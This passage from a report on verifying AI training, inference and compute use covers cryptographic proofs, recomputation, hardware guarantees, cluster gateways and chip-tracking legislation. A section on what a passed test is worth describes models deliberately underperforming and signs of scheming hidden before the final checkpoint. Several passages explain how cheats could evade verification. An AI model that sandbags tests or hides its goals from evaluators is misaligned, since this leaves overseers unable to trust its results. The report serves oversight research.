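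Another weakness is that the model in the proof differs slightly from the one that customers use. Proof systems work with whole numbers, whereas commercial models use floating-point numbers, which store a limited number of digits and round the rest. Solberg's whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter model picked the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A developer would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers or accept that its proofs apply to a slightly different model.

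Song's system checks the ordinary floating-point computation instead, by proving randomly chosen pieces of it to within a rounding tolerance. Under its default settings, a provider could skip just under half the computation in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073. Even in a lighter mode with only 153 samples, a proof took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. *Seal, Then Sample* also proves only a few randomly chosen chunks of a model. In a test on the small model TinyLlama, proving five random chunks took 22% as much work as a full proof. But if one of the 45 chunks that could be sampled were false, five draws would find it only about 11% of the time.

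Proofs of training are much further from frontier scale. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) handles models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters and takes between 15.7 and 130.6 seconds to answer a challenge covering 512 tokens. Large models train on trillions of tokens, and at the slower rate one prover would need about 80,000 years to cover 10 trillion, so a verifier could challenge only a tiny sample. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 17 seconds per training step for fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of parameters.

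### Running the work again

Recomputation is simpler because it only involves repeating part of the work and comparing the results. When applied to training, it is called proof-of-training-data. The developer logs the starting weights, the code, the order in which the model saw its data, and regular checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. It gives the verifier hashes of these records as training proceeds, so that the developer can't rewrite the log afterwards. The verifier later picks random stretches of the log. For each stretch, it loads the starting checkpoint, runs the logged code on the logged data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The hash of the final checkpoint must match the hash of the deployed model.

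The verifier also needs to check the starting weights, because a developer could train a model in secret and log the result as a random starting point. Generating the starting weights from a random number supplied by the verifier would prevent this. The re-run uses the real weights and data, so it has to happen somewhere both sides trust not to leak them, such as a TEE or a sealed cluster.

How many steps should the verifier repeat? Suppose that a fraction f of the logged steps is false and the verifier re-runs n steps at random. The chance of catching at least one false step is

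1 − (1 − f)^n

which is also the formula for finding altered chips by sampling. With f = 1% and n = 300, it gives 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The total length of the run doesn't matter, so for a run of a million steps the verifier would repeat only 0.03% of the work.

This result assumes that the developer fixed the log before the verifier chose which steps to re-run, and could not predict the choice. It also assumes that the log covers all the training that shaped the model, which brings back the problem of undeclared workloads. Finally, it assumes that re-running a false step always exposes it. If re-runs exposed false steps only half the time, the chance of detection would fall to 1 − 0.995^300, or 78%.

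Rare cheating is the most serious difficulty. If one step in a million-step run is false, re-running 300 random steps has a 0.03% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would require re-running 950,000. One false step could be enough, since the developer could use it to swap in weights trained elsewhere. A sensible verifier would therefore also re-run the steps where the weights changed most.

Honest re-runs can fail to match as well, because of floating-point rounding. In one common 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 gives 2,048, because the format cannot represent 2,049. So (2,048 + 1) + 1 = 2,048, while 2,048 + (1 + 1) = 2,050. A GPU splits long sums among many small processors, and the split can vary with the chip, the software and the number of requests it handles at once. In training, each small difference feeds into the next step and may grow. The verifier can allow some tolerance, which a cheat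 could exploit, or require software that fixes the order of every sum. *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026), by the organisers of a research meeting in May 2026, still listed strong guarantees from partial re-runs as an open problem.

When a verifier re-runs a model's answers rather than its training, a tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and every later word may then change. At the May meeting, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that deals with this. But as Song points out, such checks require the weights, the full prompt and the random seed, which a customer of a closed model never has. Only auditors with special access can therefore use recomputation on closed models.

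*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a faster check that doesn't repeat the whole computation. The developer commits to every intermediate value in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only those along a sampled path through the network. Verification takes about 12 milliseconds. The method gives up secrecy for speed, because the proof includes the weights along the path. One path also covers very little of the computation.

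### What researchers consider ready

FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted the May meeting, the AViD workshop, which brought more than 100 researchers and engineers to San Francisco. According to FAR.AI's report, *AViD Workshop 2026*, proving which version of a model is running appears both feasible with current methods and commercially useful. It would also help developers notice if an insider tampered with a model. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype.

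The report is more cautious about larger workloads. It describes confidential computing as typically unsuitable for large-scale training or for running the biggest models, whose weights fill several terabytes, though NVIDIA's rack-sized systems should make running those models easier. It calls real-time zero-knowledge proofs for frontier models "an increasingly plausible prospect in coming years", and Solberg's November results fit that forecast. It treats proofs about training, including how much computation a developer used, as a direction for future research. It judges many of the approaches "not yet ready to deploy at scale". The Google trial three months later does little to change that judgement, because it involved only one small model on one chip.

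### Self-proving models

The self-proving models that ARIA funds give a different kind of proof, one that shows a particular answer is correct. A simple program can check the proof, so the user can rely on the answer without trusting the model. For example, if a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 210 and 66, the model could answer 6 and add that 16 × 66 − 5 × 210 = 6. The program checks the arithmetic and confirms that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 66 and 210 must also divide 16 × 66 − 5 × 210, which is 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6.

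A proof that an answer is correct reveals nothing about the model that produced it. The answer could have come from a stolen model, a model trained on forbidden data, or a person working by hand. FlashProve can instead show that a particular model gave an answer, even if the answer is wrong. Proof-of-training-data shows how a developer trained a model, even if the model is dangerous. A regulator will usually want to know about the model or its training, and whether a model is safe is not a question with a checkable right answer. ARIA's project would therefore help mainly where an AI system does work that has such an answer.

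### What a passed test is worth

A TEE or a zero-knowledge proof can establish that a certain model passed a certain test, but the test may still be bad. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) makes this distinction for public agencies that use AI to help judge funding applications. Attestation can show that the agency used the declared model and scoring rules on the unaltered application, but not that the resulting judgement was fair or scientifically correct.

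Secrecy makes some tests better. A model that has seen the questions in training scores too highly, and a double-blind test guards against that. But a developer can still choose which results to show. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on a public leaderboard, as MINT Research notes. Even if a TEE had signed all 27 scores and each was genuine, publishing only the best one would have misled the public. Requiring a log of every run, including failures, would fix this.

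A model may also undermine the test by deliberately underperforming, a possibility Schnabl and colleagues mention, and a TEE would sign its score like any other. Apollo Research evaluates AI systems for deception. MINT Research reports that Apollo expects signs of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own, to peak partway through training and then disappear from view before the final version, the only one that everybody tests. Apollo so wants outsiders to examine intermediate checkpoints and training data. The log behind proof-of-training-data would already contain both, and an auditor could test the checkpoints inside a TEE without taking a copy.

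## Checking how AI chips and data centres are used

A rule about AI needs something that an outsider can measure, and many proposals choose compute, the amount of computation that goes into a model. The usual source of the argument for compute is the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) paper *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). As Ansari summarises the argument, outsiders can detect a large training run by its buildings and electricity use, governments can deny people advanced chips, and anyone can count operations. Data and algorithms are far easier to copy and hide. Governments would also need to step in in only a few places. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that ASML alone makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips and that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips.

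Rules usually turn this into a compute threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. An American executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports above 10^26. To see what the higher figure means in practice, suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a realistic rate for an H100 in training:

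10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

That is about 290 days on 10,000 chips, or 29 days on 100,000. A verifier that knows how many chips a developer has, and for how long, can roughly estimate the largest training run the developer could have done, without seeing any code. Nobody currently checks how much computing power developers use for training, and Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures.

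### Licences and limits inside the chip

*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by Kulp and colleagues at the research institute RAND, proposes two controls intended to let American firms export AI chips that the rules otherwise restrict. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions of the chips or their surroundings that report on or limit the chips' use. Under offline licensing, a GPU needs a signed licence and drops to 1% of its performance when the licence expires. Under "fixed set", a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a group of chips authorised in advance, so a buyer can't combine many small purchases into one large cluster.

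Much of the groundwork for the controls exists, according to Ansari's account of the RAND study. The H100 counts its own operations, and Intel sells processors with features that customers unlock by licence. RAND was less confident that the controls would survive physical attack, and called for more research on chips in an adversary's possession. Ansari says hardware-enforced licensing still needs research and development, and considers limits on communication between chips speculative. Startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, so a limit on fast links may matter less each year.

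### The design that ARIA commissioned

ARIA commissioned a three-part study of a more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG). *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the overview. Its other authors, Dalrymple and Ammann, have both led ARIA's Safeguarded AI, and Dalrymple devised the original flexHEG concept. The study is ARIA's most direct link to compute governance, but it produced reports, not hardware.

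The design puts a small, open-source chip called a guarantee processor next to each AI chip or group of chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) favours placing it on the AI chip's data path, an arrangement called an interlock. All data and instructions then reach the AI chip through the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor can therefore monitor the work even if the AI chip's secret design isn't trusted, and it also encrypts outgoing data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on the fast links between GPUs would take computing power equal to about 3% of an H100's. The easiest place for an interlock may be the network card, which data centre operators can already replace with one from another maker.

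To count the compute behind a model, each guarantee processor signs a receipt for the operations its chip performed and sends it with the result. Other guarantee processors add up the receipts and sign a statement that the total was below the threshold. The regulator sees only that statement. The total would be too low if some computation reached the cluster disguised as ordinary training data. Petrie and colleagues think this problem can be solved, but they have not solved it.

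A sealed enclosure protects both chips. For checking past use, the enclosure only needs to show signs of tampering, provided that somebody inspects it. For a promise about future use, it must also respond to tampering, because an owner who has decided to break the promise won't mind leaving evidence. A fine conductive mesh runs through its walls, and if anything breaks the mesh, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys and can permanently disable the AI chip. IBM sells small security modules with enclosures of this general type. AI chips are harder to enclose because each gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the walls. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat even the best enclosures available today.

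The rules can change after installation. Petrie and colleagues suggest that each guarantee processor could require a firmware update about every three months and block the AI chip if none arrives. Depending on the configuration, either the chip's owner alone or a group of states could approve new rules.

Dalrymple's original idea was stricter about privacy. The chips would enforce an agreed set of rules without reporting anything, and the rules would forbid later updates from adding surveillance. The 2025 study, which Dalrymple co-wrote, judges this version probably infeasible, at least at first. A chip running a search for security holes in software can't detect whether its user intends to repair them or exploit them. The scheme would also need almost flawless hardware from the start, with no inspectors to catch failures. The study therefore concentrates on chips that help their owners prove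 claims, with automatic enforcement as an option.

The essay that Ammann co-wrote in a personal capacity for the Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes a three-year public programme of about $30m to build a working prototype. It argues that no company has the right mix of skills and incentives to do this alone. The sum is smaller than Scaling Trust's budget, but none of ARIA's listed projects is such a programme. The closest by title is the small seed grant on hardware-level verification. It is unclear whether any other funder has taken up the proposal.

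### Recording what goes in and out

Other researchers put less weight on the AI chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, so that no single failure defeats the whole system. Their measures include security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices, inspectors, cameras and protection for whistleblowers. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative propose "digital perimeters". These would record commitments to all of a cluster's traffic, and the operator could not change those commitments later.

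*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a design for a gateway on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway hashes the content of everything that passes through and sends the verifier only the hashes, while the prover keeps the data. Later the verifier picks hashes at random, and the prover has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the work. If a prover misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 of these checks would have a 96% chance of exposing it, by the sampling formula for recomputation.

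Each side supplies some of the gateway's parts and needs to trust only its own. Passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre without electronics, give each side a copy of what the other side's parts send. This lets the prover confirm that only hashes reach the verifier. The gateway also overwrites parts of the traffic that could carry hidden messages, which requires random numbers that neither side controls. To generate them, each side commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers and combine them.

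Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, but they have not yet tested the whole design. The largest known gap comes from the rounding differences that make exact re-runs difficult, because they leave room to hide information in a model's answers. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that gives identical results on every run would narrow the gap. The gateway is meant only to keep the results of a secret computation from leaving the building, so the computation itself could still run. The design also relies on inspectors having ruled out every other way for data to get out.

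### Work that nobody declared

A verifier can check a declared training run against its records, but an undeclared workload has no records to check. To detect undeclared work, the verifier has to account for how every chip was used in every hour, which Petrie and colleagues call compute accounting. The receipts for all declared work should add up to the chips' total capacity.

Small gaps in the accounts matter. In a year, 10,000 chips provide 87.6 million chip-hours. At the rate used above, an unexplained 3% of that time is enough for about 4 × 10^24 operations. That is well under the EU's threshold, but a treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, and listed by Koopmanschap and Barten, would ban training above 10^24 operations. Repairs, idle time and inefficient code could easily explain a gap of 3%, so the verifier would struggle to tell an honest operator from a dishonest one.

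Perfect accounts would still cover only the chips that the verifier knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has used public sources to locate facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and to trace 15.7 million chips to an owner. They think further work would trace most of the rest but leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre of about 10,000 H100s, mainly by its cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 looks much like a hospital or a supermarket from above, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

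How much this matters depends on the threshold. At the rate in the worked example, 100 chips would take 290 days to reach 10^24 operations. Reaching 10^27, the threshold for a ban in two other proposals, would take 100,000 chips the same time. A site with 100,000 chips would be hard to hide, though Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a determined owner could do it. Enforcers of a ban at 10^24 could not rely on finding hidden sites and would have to track chips from the factory onwards.

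### Two views of what is ready

Ansari disagrees with Koopmanschap and Barten about where verification is weakest. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. Physical inspections and coarse monitoring of power use can be deployed now. Counting operations on the chip, proofs of training and flexHEG still need research and development, and a scheme in which several states must sign before a training run can start is speculative. For the most important mechanisms, Ansari expects a wait of "6 to 8+ years", based on an earlier estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four for wide adoption. Control over chip manufacturing could spread to more countries by about 2032 on Ansari's pessimistic assumptions, or 2036 on the optimistic ones. The countries that want chips with the new mechanisms might therefore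 lose the power to insist on them before the chips arrive.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not use a readiness scale, and they consider existing technology sufficient for monitoring known sites. Inspectors would have continuous access and could have a site's power cut if they could not resolve a doubt about it. They think better chips would make verification cheaper and less disruptive, but a treaty could start without them. The approach is weakest against hidden computing capacity, especially amounts below 10,000 H100s.

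Much of the disagreement comes from what each analysis leaves out. Koopmanschap and Barten set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, and their fallback requires a state to let foreign inspectors shut down its most valuable computers. A state that agreed to this would not need flexHEG, and Ansari's timetable is the relevant one for states that refuse. Hidden sites are a problem whether or not a state agrees.

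### Where the chips are

Checking a chip's location is much simpler than checking its work, and is the kind of check that has come closest to becoming law. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, as in attestation, and times the signed reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this for under $1m over several years. As with attestation, someone who stole the chip's key could answer for it from elsewhere.

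American law does not yet require such checks. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop chips being smuggled to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft would accept facility inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. In November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the annual defence bill. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed a set of chip measures for that bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes his support as the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to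 China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act is probably another, but as of 4 December Congress had not yet published or passed the package.

NVIDIA's position is unclear. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, has called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, who sponsors the Act, says that NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review asked NVIDIA in October about its Fleet Intelligence software, but the company has not confirmed Foster's account or said publicly that its products can do what the Act demands.

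### Objections to controls in hardware

A mechanism that can switch off a chip is an attractive target for saboteurs, and buyers may suspect that the maker has kept a back door. Petrie and Aarne, like Bellemare, would publish the design and check samples of finished chips. They also suggest fitting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and acting only when two agree, though they admit that extra suppliers could give saboteurs more ways in. In their design with Ammann and Dalrymple, nobody can trigger the tamper response remotely. Compulsory updates are harder to defend, because anyone who can withhold an update can stop the chips. Using the hardware only to verify claims avoids that danger but gives up automatic enforcement.

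Some critics worry more about governments than about hackers. Ansari warns that central control over compute could entrench large AI companies, suppress open research and help authoritarian rulers, and that better engineering can't remove these tensions. Petrie and colleagues concede that a global scheme would have "significant potential for abuse". But they argue that several rival states would have to approve each rule, and that hardware used only for verification gives states no coercive power they lack today, since determined governments can already carry out comprehensive surveillance. The first argument is stronger, because making surveillance cheaper can increase it even where it was already possible.

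Millions of chips already in use have none of these features. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier development after a manufacturer starts work. Modified network cards, seals and cameras could cover existing machines sooner, but with weaker security. Petrie and Aarne aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the current wave of data centre construction. That now looks out of reach because, according to Ansari, nobody had fabricated a flexHEG or tested one against physical attack as of April 2026.

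Efficiency gains weaken any fixed compute threshold. Developers need less compute each year for the same abilities, and they can improve a finished model with a small fraction of its original training compute or by letting it compute for longer on each answer. Regulators can lower the threshold, but that covers many more developers and makes hidden sites harder to find. Ansari concludes that tests of what models can do will have to supplement compute rules. Regulators would then use compute mainly to identify which developers to examine.

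States may refuse to trust foreign chips. Petrie and colleagues propose starting with existing designs under joint review, then moving to chips made in factories that all parties monitor. Cankaya and colleagues doubt that inspection can establish enough trust in a chip, citing a survey that found no single technique adequate against a highly capable adversary. Their gateway avoids this problem for the monitoring equipment, but the facility that re-runs the work needs its own protection.

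An agreement can hold even if verification is imperfect. In a simple model by Petrie and colleagues, an agreement is stable if verification catches cheats soon enough to keep their chance of winning the AI race at or below 75%, provided that states see at least a 10% risk of catastrophe from racing and do not value victory much more than the present balance of power. In their example, victory is worth 1.5 times as much as that balance. If defeat and catastrophe count as zero, racing is then worth about 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.01 times the value of that balance, almost the same as staying in the agreement. A state that valued victory more, or saw less danger in racing, would need stronger assurance that it could catch its rivals.
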